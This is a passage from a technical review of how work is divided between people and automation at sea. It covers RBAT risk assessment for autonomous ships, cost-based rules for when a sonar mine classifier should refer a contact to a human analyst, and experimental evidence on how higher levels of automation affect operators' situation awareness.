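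Unlike many risk assessments, RBAT does not normally use the probability that a system will fail. Hoem and Kvinnesland (2025), in *RBAT Part 3 Method development*, explain that this probability is hard to estimate for software because a design error can be present from the first day and stay hidden until particular circumstances arise. Leaving it out is a sensible way to avoid invented numbers, but it means that, by default, software that misses one kayak a year gets the same rating as software that misses one every night.

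### A night look-out assessed by two methods

In this example, a cargo ship follows a coast at 12 knots at night. Software combines radar, AIS and camera images, and the designer wants to know how much of the look-out's work the software could take over, leaving aside what the rules permit. The table shows one plausible result from Parasuraman and colleagues' procedure and one from RBAT. The entries are judgements, and other analysts could reach different ones.

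| Part of the look-out | Choosing and testing a level | RBAT |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking large ships by radar and AIS | High automation: the software is reliable here, and manual plotting takes the officer's attention from other contacts | Software may do it if a separate radar alarm and an officer can each catch an error |
| Detecting an unlit kayak | Medium automation: the software highlights possible objects while a person keeps searching, because a miss could be fatal | Software may do it if a person also watches actively; an officer who waits for an alarm does not count |
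| Classifying a trawler from its lights | Medium automation: the software proposes a class and the officer decides, to maintain understanding and skill | Software may do it alone if a collision alarm and an officer would catch the danger despite a wrong class |
| Watching through hours with no traffic | Give the person some of the searching and classifying to do, because passive monitoring encourages complacency | Keep a person on active supervision where there would be little time to respond to a missed contact |

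The methods agree about large ships and nearly agree about the kayak, though for different reasons. Under the first, the designer keeps a person searching because the software is unreliable and a miss would have serious consequences. Under RBAT, the reason is that the software cannot raise an alarm about something it has not detected. The kayak has no AIS transmitter and may return no useful radar echo, so only the camera is left to detect it. If the kayak becomes visible half a nautical mile ahead, a ship at 12 knots reaches it in two and a half minutes. At 5 knots the ship would take six minutes, so a speed limit might help more than another alarm.

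RBAT also gives a reason to have someone look out of the window. An officer who watches the same camera that feeds the software can catch a kayak that the software failed to recognise, but neither can detect it if salt covers the lens. The officer's own eyes, or a separate camera, would protect against both failures.

The two procedures give different answers about who should classify the trawler. An analyst using RBAT can leave it to the software, because the collision alarm works from range and bearing and does not depend on what the contact is. The other procedure favours leaving the decision with the officer, even if the software is more accurate, because an officer who never classifies contacts may understand the traffic less well and lose practice. RBAT checks for skills that training cannot maintain, but only where a safeguard needs a person to act. It does not count a general understanding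 of the traffic as a benefit.

The larger disagreement is about quiet hours, when there is nothing to see. Active supervision improves a ship's rating under RBAT, and job descriptions and procedures must assign it to someone. The method's list of hindrances includes information that is easy to miss, but not quiet hours. RBAT also counts a safeguard as either qualifying or not, so it cannot account for a person who detects less as the watch goes on, as Mackworth's observers did. The designer therefore needs to test whether officers can keep up active supervision for a whole watch before accepting it as a safeguard.

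### Evidence that the methods lead to safer ships

EMSA's *Testing of RBAT on Specific Cases of MASS Concepts* (2022) reports a trial of the method on three imagined vessels: a small cargo ship, a small passenger ferry and a larger ferry with a crew on the bridge. Five DNV employees carried out the trial in three half-day workshops and finished the remaining functions at their desks. Three of the five later helped to write the 2025 method description.

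In one of their cases, which is close to the look-out example, a hardware fault stopped the cargo ship's system from detecting vessels and objects while a remote operator actively supervised it. The team credited operator intervention, holding position and dropping anchor as safeguards, rated them "very high" and rated the risk medium. In the small ferry case, the navigation system produced wrong values without triggering an alarm while under passive supervision. The team rated this risk high, as only the system's own recovery functions were left.

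The two cases do not show that active supervision made the difference, because the first concerned one action and a hardware fault, while the second concerned the whole of navigation and an error in its output. The safeguards in the first case would also probably get a lower rating by the standards of 2025. Anchoring does not help a ship that can still steer but has failed to see another vessel, because somebody must notice the danger before dropping the anchor.

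The trial showed that analysts could use RBAT to separate medium risks from high ones, and it led to many corrections. It did not compare RBAT with another method or follow a ship into service. Hoem and Kvinnesland report that DNV has since used RBAT in real projects, where the hardest part was deciding which safeguards to count. They describe it as the only method made specifically for autonomous and remotely operated vessels. That claim seems inconsistent with *Risk analysis procedure for autonomous ships*, which the Japan Ship Technology Research Association produced with Japan's National Maritime Research Institute for the MEGURI2040 programme. The European Commission (2023) proposed RBAT for international use in *Union submission to the 107th session of the International Maritime Organization's Maritime Safety Committee*, but this official support is not evidence that RBAT prevents accidents.

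Johnson's team used interdependence analysis to prepare for the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, and won. The US defence research agency DARPA ran the contest, in which people remotely controlled a simulated robot. The win is a good sign for the method, but it also depended on the team's software and operators, and the contest measured completed tasks, not safety.

Better evidence would come from giving several design teams the same look-out problem and different methods, then testing the resulting bridges with working officers. None of the studies described here did this. A single designer can still do the testing. The FAA standard requires tests with representative users in realistic conditions, both when the automation works and when it fails. Such a test could show whether an officer notices the kayak after the software has missed it.

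## When should the machine classify a contact itself, and when should it ask a person?

A machine can propose a class for every contact and leave the decision to a person, but this works only while the person can keep up. A seabed survey can produce thousands of sonar contacts, many of them rocks. The designer can instead let the machine classify the clear cases and refer the doubtful ones to a person, but then needs a rule for deciding which cases are clear. Below, "threat" means any contact that the crew must not miss, such as a mine.

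### A score and a threshold

Many classifiers give each contact a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Signal detection theory describes such a machine in the same way as Mackworth's observers. The scores of harmless contacts form one bell curve, and the scores of threats form another whose middle lies d′ standard deviations higher. If t is the distance of the threshold above the middle of the harmless curve, then:

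hit rate = Φ(d′ − t)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−t)

Φ, the inverse of z, converts a distance in standard deviations into a proportion. Better sonar or training raises d′ and can reduce both kinds of error, while moving the threshold, like changing an observer's criterion, reduces one kind only by increasing the other.

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, simulated two mine detectors that differed only in their threshold for marking a sonar image as containing a mine. The detector with the higher threshold marked 39 of the 50 images that contained a mine and 6 of the 50 that did not. The other marked 45 and 12. Both classified 83 of the 100 images correctly, with a d′ of about 2, but the one with the lower threshold found six more mines and raised six more false alarms. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm each kind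 of error does and how common mines are.

### Why most alarms about rare threats are false

At sea, threats are far rarer than one image in two. Take a much better machine, with a hit rate of 95%, a false-alarm rate of 2% and therefore a d′ of 3.7. Give it 100,000 contacts, of which one in 1,000 is a threat. It raises 95 alarms for the 100 threats and 1,998 for the 99,900 harmless contacts. The share of alarms that are real is:

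95 ÷ (95 + 1,998) = 4.5%

With a threat rate r, a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F, the share of alarms that are real threats is rH ÷ (rH + (1 − r)F). The false alarms outnumber the hits because harmless contacts outnumber threats by 999 to 1.

If the designer raises the threshold until only 0.05% of harmless contacts cause an alarm, the share of alarms that are real rises to 57%, but the share of threats detected falls to 66%. The machine is right far more often when it gives no alarm than when it gives one. At the original threshold, 97,907 contacts cause no alarm, and only 5 of them, about one in 20,000, are threats.

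Rarity also distorts any probability the machine displays. Suppose engineers train a classifier on images of which half contain mines, and it gives a contact a 95% chance of being a mine. That is odds of 19 to 1, but it assumes that half of all contacts are mines, as in the training set. Where only one contact in 1,000 is a mine, the odds become 19 to 999, a probability of 1.9%. The designer has to make this correction before using the probability in any rule.

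### The referral rule

Let p be the corrected probability that a contact is a threat. The machine has three choices, each with an expected cost:

- **Call it harmless:** p × cost of a miss
- **Call it a threat:** (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- **Refer it:** cost of a referral, if the person never errs

The machine should classify a contact itself only when the expected loss from calling it harmless, or from calling it a threat, is lower than the loss from referring it to a person. If p is the probability that the contact is a threat, the machine calls it harmless when p is below the referral loss divided by the loss from a miss, and a threat when p is above 1 minus the referral loss divided by the loss from a false alarm.

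Suppose a referral carries a loss of 1, which might represent a minute of an analyst's time. A false alarm carries a loss of 20, because a vehicle goes back to inspect a rock, and a miss carries a loss of 1,000. The lower threshold is then 1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.001 and the upper one is 1 − 1 ÷ 20 = 0.95. The analyst classifies any contact with a p between the two. In the earlier example, a contact that triggers the machine's alarm has a p of 0.045, so it goes to the analyst. A contact that triggers no alarm has a p of 0.00005, so the machine classifies it itself.

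The lower threshold depends heavily on how much worse it is to miss a mine than to refer a contact to a person, and nobody knows that ratio well. If missing a mine is more than about 20,000 times as bad, which is plausible for a mine that could sink a ship, even the silent contacts are worth checking, and the machine should not clear any contact alone.

Real analysts make mistakes, and the cost of a referral has to include them:

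referral cost = checking time + p × analyst's miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × analyst's false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

If the analyst misses 10% of threats and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless contacts, the expected loss from asking is 2 + 99p, where p is the probability that the contact is a threat. The lower threshold then rises from 0.001 to 0.0022, and the upper one falls from 0.95 to 0.15.

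| Threat probability | Call it harmless | Call it a threat | Refer to a perfect analyst | Refer to the analyst who errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 20.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 19.8 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 10 | 1 | 51.5 |
| 0.97 | 970 | 0.6 | 1 | 98.0 |

The third row shows why the upper threshold moves so far. When a contact has an even chance of being a mine, an analyst who wrongly clears one mine in ten does more damage than a needless inspection, so it is better to send the vehicle back without asking. A designer could still show the analyst such contacts for information, provided the analyst cannot cancel the inspection.

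### One decider, or a division between two

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) apply the same kind of reasoning to a whole task. Their criterion for assigning a detection task to a person or automation uses the miss and false-alarm rates of each, the costs and benefits of each outcome, and the prior probability of the event. It also works for comparing different modes of automation. The next table applies it to the 100,000 contacts, with the same costs and the same fallible analyst, and adds an arrangement in which the analyst reviews only the machine's alarms.

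| Arrangement | Threats missed | False alarms | Contacts checked by a person | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 5 | 1,998 | 0 | 44,960 |
| Analyst alone | 10 | 4,995 | 100,000 | 209,900 |
| Analyst reviews the alarms | 14.5 | 100 | 2,093 | 18,591 |

Having an analyst review the machine's alarms gives the lowest total loss because it removes 95% of the false alarms with only 2,093 checks. It also misses the most threats, because the analyst never sees the 5 that the machine missed and wrongly rejects 9.5 of the 95 that it found. If the loss from each miss is set above about 3,800 instead of at 1,000, acting on every alarm gives a lower total loss than letting the analyst reject some. A human check on a machine's alarms therefore saves work but can make the system less safe.

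At 30 seconds each, 2,093 checks also take more than 17 hours. If the analyst has only half that time, the designer has to raise the penalty for each referral until the referrals fit. With a penalty of 5, the machine would refer contacts with p between 0.005 and 0.75 to a perfect analyst, instead of those between 0.001 and 0.95.

The contacts to keep referring to a person longest are those with a p of about 0.02. With these costs, referral to a perfect analyst saves the most there, because calling the contact harmless and calling it a threat both have an expected cost of nearly 20. Referral saves less at a p of 0.5, because the machine can call the contact a threat for an expected cost of 10.

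*Human-in-the-Loop Signature Bootstrapping for UAV Hyperspectral PFM-1 Mine Detection* (2026) recommends that tests of detectors for finding land mines in drone images include a count of how many candidates a person must review before reaching each mine. This count matters because a detector can separate mines from background well overall and still rank some false alarms above a mine. The paper also warns against giving up if a small first batch contains no mines, since the first one may come later in the list. Its suggested stopping rules include a fixed inspection budget.

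### Learning when to defer

The rule above uses the same analyst error rates for every contact. But analysts may be good at recognising a mine on flat sand and poor at recognising one half buried among rocks. If a contact on sand and a contact among rocks both have a p of 0.04, it may be worth referring only the one on sand.

Learning-to-defer algorithms try to discover such differences from data. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) sets out a method that learns two functions from examples that include the expert's decisions. A classifier predicts the class, and a "rejector" decides whether the classifier or the expert should make the prediction. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) extends the choice to several experts and suggests this cost for deferring to one of them:

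cost = α × (1 if the expert is wrong, 0 if right) + β

Here β is the fixed penalty for asking the expert, and α is the penalty when the expert is wrong. This is the same as the earlier referral cost, except that α is the same for misses and false alarms. A survey company could use one set of values for a junior analyst, who costs less but makes more errors, and another for a senior analyst.

The classifier and the rule for when to ask a person should be trained together, because the classifier that is most accurate alone may work poorly with a person. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, argue for classifiers that make up for the person's weaknesses instead of minimising average error. If analysts reliably recognise mines on sand, the classifier should learn to recognise mines among rocks, even if it becomes less accurate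 on sand.

Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Who Should Predict?* that finding a good pair of classifier and rule for when to ask a person is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This holds even for simple linear functions and even when a pair with no errors exists. They offer an exact method for moderately sized problems and an approximate training method for larger ones, which did well on their datasets.

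In practice, a navy would need to give the algorithm examples of its analysts' decisions, and those examples can go out of date when the staff, the sonar or the seabed changes. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites work on experts who vary, data that shift over time and limits on each expert's workload.

### How much a second look adds

Surveyors checked sonar images twice even before automation. Hydro International's *Automated Side-scan Data Analysis* describes how a junior hydrographer at the company SAIC scanned the images and a more senior one verified the data, in order to miss fewer objects. A machine could do the first scan, and a person could then review all the images.

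Suppose the machine misses 5% of threats and the person misses 10%, both examine every contact, and either can raise the alarm. Out of 10,000 threats, the machine misses 500. If their errors are independent, the person also misses 10% of those, so 50 threats (0.5%) get past both. If the person instead misses 60% of the threats the machine missed, 300 (3%) get past both. The person misses 1,000 threats in total in either case, but catches 450 of the machine's 500 misses in the first case and only 200 in the second.

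Acting on an alarm from either the machine or the analyst produces more false alarms. With the false-alarm rates used earlier, 2% for the machine and 5% for the analyst, at least one of them would raise a false alarm on 6.9% of harmless contacts if their errors were independent.

The operator and the machine can make errors on the same contacts because they look at the same picture, as when a bridge officer and the software share one camera. They can also do so because the operator saw the machine's answer before forming an opinion. A second pass from another direction reduces the first problem, and having the operator judge before seeing the machine's answer reduces the second. Their separate error rates aren't enough to determine whether both miss 0.5% of threats or 3%, so the test has to record which threats each one missed.

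Evidence from medicine shows that people and machines can make different errors even when they have the same information. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases, which give a doctor and a machine the same input. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because the systematic errors of people and AI systems differed and partly cancelled out. This result does not establish whether the same is true for sonar images.

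### Tests with sonar images and ships

Knocton and colleagues tested how well 70 adults from a university community, none of them sonar specialists, could detect mines in sonar images with and without a machine's help. The researchers had inserted a mine into half of the images. In some blocks, a box marked where the machine had detected a mine. People were right 70% of the time in their first unaided block and 84% in their second. With the machine's help, they were right 81% and 82% of the time. The machine itself was right 83% of the time.

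Signal detection theory implies that people making ideal use of the boxes could have reached about 90% if their errors and the machine's had been independent. They did no better than people or the machine alone, and with the machine that gave more false alarms, their sensitivity was significantly lower than in the second unaided block. Telling them the false-alarm rate increased their trust and kept their criterion steady, but did not improve their sensitivity.

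Trained people did not gain much from automatic cues either. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) analysed results from 36 active-duty military personnel with formal training in this kind of search. Each searched four sets of sonar data during about 24 hours awake. In three of the sets, the cues were circles around possible targets, and the searcher could accept or reject each circle. In the rested sessions, they found 79.4% of the main targets with the circles and 78.7% without. They accepted 26.8% of the wrong circles and rejected 21.7% of the right ones.

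If those last two figures held for the 2,093 alarms in the earlier calculation, an analyst would throw out about 21 of the 95 real threats and let through about 540 false alarms. The comparison is rough, because targets were probably more common in the experiment. The hit rate stayed near 80% through the night, but everyone had the circles in the two late sessions, so the circles may not be the reason. Smith and colleagues withheld the machine's own hit and false-alarm rates for security reasons, so readers can't tell whether it would have done better alone.

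A more reliable machine does not necessarily make people better at telling targets from non-targets. In *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) gave 12 expert analysts radar images with machine markings that varied in reliability. When the markings were more reliable, the analysts had more hits but also more false alarms, as one would expect if they had become more willing to agree with the machine.

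A machine's average reliability can also hide the conditions in which it is reliable or unreliable. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, 98 students viewed 96 simulated submarine periscope images of warships and merchant ships, with advice from a machine on each ship's class and heading. The advice was right half the time overall, but it was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. A rule based on visibility could leave the clear third of the images to the machine, whereas a rule based on the average would refer every image to a person.

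Several trials at sea have divided the work by such conditions. *Human in the loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition* (2019) used images from mine-hunting exercises off Belgium and a map of how hard it was to recognise objects on each part of the seabed. The map determined whether the operator or the computer analysed an image. Lopera Tellez (2019), in *Underwater threat recognition*, also took account of image resolution. Williams, Couillard and Dugelay (2014), in *On human perception and automatic target recognition*, compared several divisions of labour on data from a mine search and measured recognition against human effort, which is the right comparison for a navy with few analysts. All three conclude that combining people and algorithms is useful.

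Speed is another reason to combine computer vision with human viewing. R&D World describes a test by the University of California San Diego and the US Navy on 450 sonar images, in which the combined method was considerably faster than inspection by an expert.

### When the machine meets a new seabed

All of these rules depend on a probability that remains accurate in new waters, and recent results give little reason to assume that it will. Powarzyński, Sigiel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Deep Object Detection Architectures for Automatic Target Recognition*, trained five detectors on sonar images from five missions by underwater vehicles and tested them on two complete missions excluded from the training. The targets were the same three mine-like objects throughout.

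Each detector received a score from 0 to 1 for how well it found and outlined the objects without adding false ones. The best score was 0.614 on the first new mission and 0.084 on the second. The detector that did best on images from the training missions came last on the first new mission, with 0.064. The ranking on that mission is uncertain because it had only 21 marked targets, but the second had 251, and every detector did badly on it.

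False alarms were a large part of the problem. On the second mission, at most 5.2% of the detections labelled as cylinders were correct, even among image patches known to contain a target. On patches with no marked target, the detector with the fewest false alarms produced about one for every four patches. That is roughly 17,000 false alarms across the mission's 68,741 patches, although one object could appear in several patches. Powarzyński and colleagues recommend using such detectors to rank contacts for a human analyst, and checking their performance for each mission.

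Canadian defence researchers had reached a similar conclusion earlier (DRDC, 2013). Their system performed well on a large and difficult set of sonar data, but only with carefully chosen thresholds, and it generally needed recalibrating in a new sonar environment. Until someone has recalibrated the system with local data, the safest rule on an unfamiliar seabed is to refer a wide range of contacts to a person.

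### What 106 experiments found

The sonar results fit a wider pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. In tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as classification, the second gap was 0.27.

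The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

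Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a later review, relies on this analysis and presents the hotel result as the consistent trend in decision tasks. This overstates the evidence, since the bird result comes from the same experiment and the effects varied widely between studies.

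The finding is weak evidence against referral because few of the experiments tested referral. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the work in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, which could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. The case for referring only selected contacts therefore depends more on arithmetic than on experiments.

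To use the comparison with the better partner, a designer also has to know which partner is better. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, so machines probably outperform people on more of these tasks now. But a designer who relied on the earlier validation score would have badly overestimated the machine on a seabed like that of the second Polish mission.

### Human review during a seabed survey

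A commercial system announced in November 2026 lets people review contacts during the survey. According to Seapower Magazine's *Bedrock Ocean Exploration Launches Onboard Automated Target Recognition with Real-Time Human Review* (2026), a company press release, Bedrock's underwater vehicles run a detection model at the end of each survey line, usually in less than a minute. When a vehicle surfaces, it sends the position and sonar image of each contact ashore. The whole process typically takes under five minutes, whereas recovering and processing the data the traditional way could take days to months.

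Experts ashore can view each detection with and without the model's markings, then accept it, reject it or add a note. Bridgit Boulahanis, who heads data and solutions at Bedrock, says that "a list of coordinates from an algorithm isn't a true contact" and that mine clearance needs a person in the loop in real time.

The speed of the answer affects the consequences weighed in the referral rule. If the answer comes while the vehicle is still on site, a false alarm may require one extra pass instead of another voyage. But the vehicle has to surface to ask, which takes time and may reveal it. Charles River Analytics' *AutoTRap Onboard* advertises a vehicle that investigates its own detections without surfacing for a review. Instead of classifying a contact immediately or referring it, a vehicle can take a closer look, which can supply information missing from the first image.

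Bedrock also uses the experts' decisions to retrain its model. Rejections can teach the model to avoid false alarms, but a threat that it never marked produces no decision to learn from. The experts also receive summaries of the vehicle's sonar and magnetometer data, which give them some chance of noticing a miss. Checking a random sample of unmarked contacts would rarely help. In the earlier example, a sample of 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of including any missed threats. To measure misses, a survey team has to put known objects on the seabed and count how many the system finds.

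## What does more automation do to the operator's awareness?

An officer's awareness is harder to measure than a detector's misses, because an officer can know very little about the surrounding traffic and still have an uneventful watch. Psychologists measure awareness by asking people questions during a simulated task, and the results depend partly on how they ask.

### Two ways to ask

In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the simulator at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks about all three parts of situation awareness. On a bridge, the questions might be how many vessels are within 3 miles (perception), which of them the ship must keep clear of (understanding) and which will come closest in the next ten minutes (projection). The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulator's record.

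In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), operators answer questions while the task continues and the displays stay visible. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when ready. Researchers usually treat the time to accept as a sign of workload and the time to answer as a sign of awareness.

SAGAT blanks the screens before asking questions, so an officer has to remember a trawler's range. Because SPAM leaves the screens on, an officer who knows where to read the range does nearly as well as one who remembers it. An officer who relies on the radar plot for every range could therefore score badly on SAGAT and well on SPAM. The SAGAT score is the better indication of how that officer would cope if the plot failed.

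SPAM is awkward to use with experienced crews. *The Impact of Uncertain Contact Location on Situation Awareness and Performance* describes one experiment with students and another with expert submariners working in a real submarine combat system. The students took 2.18 seconds on average to accept a question, and the experts took 20. The experts who took longer to accept had a more accurate picture of the contacts, perhaps because they finished their work before turning to the question. The time they then took to answer, which is the part of SPAM that is meant to measure awareness, did not predict how accurate their picture was.

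The same two experiments varied how uncertain the contacts' positions were. Uncertainty increased the students' workload and moderately reduced their awareness and performance, but it had no effect on the experts' awareness or accuracy. Experts may cope better with uncertainty, or SPAM may not have been sensitive enough to detect a loss of awareness among people who took 20 seconds to accept a question.

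Both methods also involve questioning one person at a time. Michailovs (2019), in *Increased Information Integration in Future Undersea Command and Control*, describes a control-room layout in which the sonar console shows how fast a contact's bearing is changing but the target motion analysis console does not. A target motion analyst who cannot give the bearing rate may have been attentive but never seen it.

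### Where the preference for middle levels comes from

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment in which a computer adviser helped people with a navigation task and then failed. People with low awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and the loss of awareness depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from working things out to watching a machine do it. Their results suggested that an intermediate level of automation, in which the person still makes part of the decision, would protect awareness.

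In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) divided a control task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Thirty people did the task with a computer, and the study varied which functions the person and the computer performed. While the automation worked, people performed best when the computer carried out the actions. After it failed, people recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves.

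The awareness results did not simply favor a middle level of automation. People had a lower workload and higher awareness when the computer selected the option, although performance improved only slightly. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. The advice to choose a middle level usually comes from these two experiments, but the second only partly supports it.

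### Eighteen experiments put in order

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They expected more automation to improve performance while it worked but make things worse when it failed. They named this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

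They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, then ranked the results, counting two conditions as tied if they did not differ significantly. Kendall's tau compares the two rankings pair by pair. Without ties, the formula is:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose an experiment compares no sonar aid, an aid that proposes a class, and an aid that labels tracks by itself. These three conditions form three pairs. Tau is 1 if the proportion of correct labels rises with each step up in automation and −1 if it falls with each step. If the proportion rises in two pairs and falls in one, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = .33. If both aids give a higher proportion than no aid but do not differ from each other, correcting for the tie gives 2 ÷ √(3 × 2) = .816.

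Tau measures how consistently the order holds, not how large the differences are. An aid that raised the share of correct labels from 80 to 82 percent would score the same as one that raised it from 50 to 90 percent, provided both differences were significant.

The table gives the average tau for four measures and the results of the individual experiments. "Return to manual" is how well people did the task by hand after the automation stopped.

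| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Rose with more automation | Fell | No clear relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.337 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −.242 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The evidence is by far the strongest for the benefit to routine performance. The effect on workload just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the effect on awareness just passed it, with a p-value of .049. The team used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would have given p-values of about .10 for awareness and .06 for return-to-manual performance.

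Besides answers to questions, the awareness figure also includes errors that the team counted as a loss of awareness, such as following wrong advice or failing to act when the machine gave no warning. Researchers call these errors automation bias when other available evidence shows that the machine is wrong. A person may make such an error because they did not know what was happening, but they could also have seen the conflicting evidence and trusted the machine anyway.

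### The line between analysing and choosing

Onnasch and colleagues then looked for what distinguished the experiments with the strongest trade-off. Six experiments had compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. In the earlier example, the first kind of aid only proposes a class for a contact, while the second also recommends a manoeuvre. The average tau for return-to-manual performance in these six experiments was −.90.

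Their explanation was that people remember a situation better when they have to choose what to do about it. An officer who accepts a recommended turn, for example, may never have considered how much room there is to starboard. They therefore advised keeping people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever their ability to take over by hand is a serious concern. They also rejected the rule that a medium level of automation is best, because each increase seemed to have some drawback.

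The −.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after the automation stopped, and both shared two authors with the meta-analysis. Three of the six measured awareness, and two of those found no relation. The average tau for awareness across the three is about −.24, slightly weaker than the −.294 for all eleven experiments. So the evidence for a boundary concerns how well operators take over when the automation stops, and there is little sign that awareness drops sharply at the same point.

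### Managing tracks in a simulated submarine

Shayne Loft and colleagues at the University of Western Australia have tested the trade-off in a submarine task. In one version, students monitor each contact's position and heading, classify it, mark its closest point of approach and order the submarine to dive when necessary. A computer can take over part of this work.

Chen and colleagues reported three of these experiments in *Optimizing the Balance Between Task Automation and Human Manual Control* (2017). Their aid gathered and analysed information but made no decisions, so it stayed on the safer side of the proposed boundary. They compared working without it with three ways of using it:

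- **Always on:** students performed better and reported less workload, but their awareness fell.
- **Switched on and off by the student:** performance and workload improved moderately, and awareness still fell.
- **Switched on and off according to the task load:** neither performance nor workload improved, and awareness fell anyway.

Students who went back to working by hand did not do significantly worse than those who had never had the aid. The experiments differ from the meta-analysis on this point. Performance suffered instead on a task that the aid did not help with but that needed some of the same information. For example, a track manager who no longer works out how contacts are moving might be slower to notice that one is getting dangerously close. A designer who tested only whether people could take over the automated task would have missed this problem.

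*The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation* (2020), by Tatasciore and colleagues, compared working with no aid, with an aid that only gathered and analysed information, and with one that recommended decisions. Late in the task, the automation either disappeared or began to give wrong advice.

The simpler aid improved students' performance moderately, but it reduced their awareness and made them worse at the part of the task they still did alone. The more advanced aid, which recommended decisions, improved performance more and lowered workload. It also harmed the unaided part, but no more than the simpler aid did, and it did not reduce awareness any further. Students coped when they knew that either aid was off, and when the more advanced aid gave wrong advice.

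The meta-analysis suggests that awareness should fall further when the machine moves from analysing to recommending, but in this experiment the loss came with the first step. Lower workload may be part of the reason, since students with the more advanced aid had more attention to spare. If this result holds for real navy crews, choosing the simpler aid does little to protect their awareness.

In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2021), Tatasciore and colleagues compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out. The second aid did the automated tasks itself, so results on those tasks were perfect while it worked. It lowered workload and, compared with no automation, did not reduce awareness, performance on the rest of the task or return-to-manual performance.

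Late in the task, the aid misclassified contacts. Students whose aid carried out actions were less likely to notice this than those whose aid only recommended them. Immediately afterward, the first group also classified contacts less accurately than students who had worked by hand throughout.

A sonar operator who sees on the screen that the classifier is off knows to start classifying. If the classifier instead labels a fishing vessel as a merchant ship, the operator gets no signal to intervene. Good performance when the classifier is off is therefore poor evidence that operators will catch a wrong label. The *Karen* accident was closer to the mislabeling case, since nobody corrected the wrong classification.

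### Recovering from errors that give no warning

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment from the same university, in which 204 students had to keep aircraft from passing too close to each other in simulated air traffic control. For half the students, the computer highlighted pairs at the same altitude on converging paths, including some that would pass safely, and the student decided which to separate. For the other half, the computer separated the aircraft itself.

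Both versions handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six. Students with the highlighting resolved the missed conflicts faster. This fits the idea of a boundary between analysing and acting, but it could also be because those students had more practice. They had to act on all 30 conflicts, while the others had to act only on the six that the computer missed.

The students also rated their workload, fatigue and trust in the automation every three minutes. They resolved fewer missed conflicts after reporting higher workload or fatigue than their own average, and more after reporting higher trust than their average. The trust result is surprising because greater trust had preceded slower responses in an earlier experiment by the same group. In *Using Situation Awareness and Workload to Predict Performance in Submarine Track Management*, Loft (2018) recommends that automation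 which adjusts itself should respond to measures that predict performance, such as workload. Trust does not yet seem reliable enough for this.

### An autopilot in the Isefjord

The submarine students had help with the picture of their surroundings. On a merchant ship, the most familiar automation is the autopilot, which steers while the officer still has to follow the traffic. In *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues tested whether an autopilot affects awareness of the ship's surroundings.

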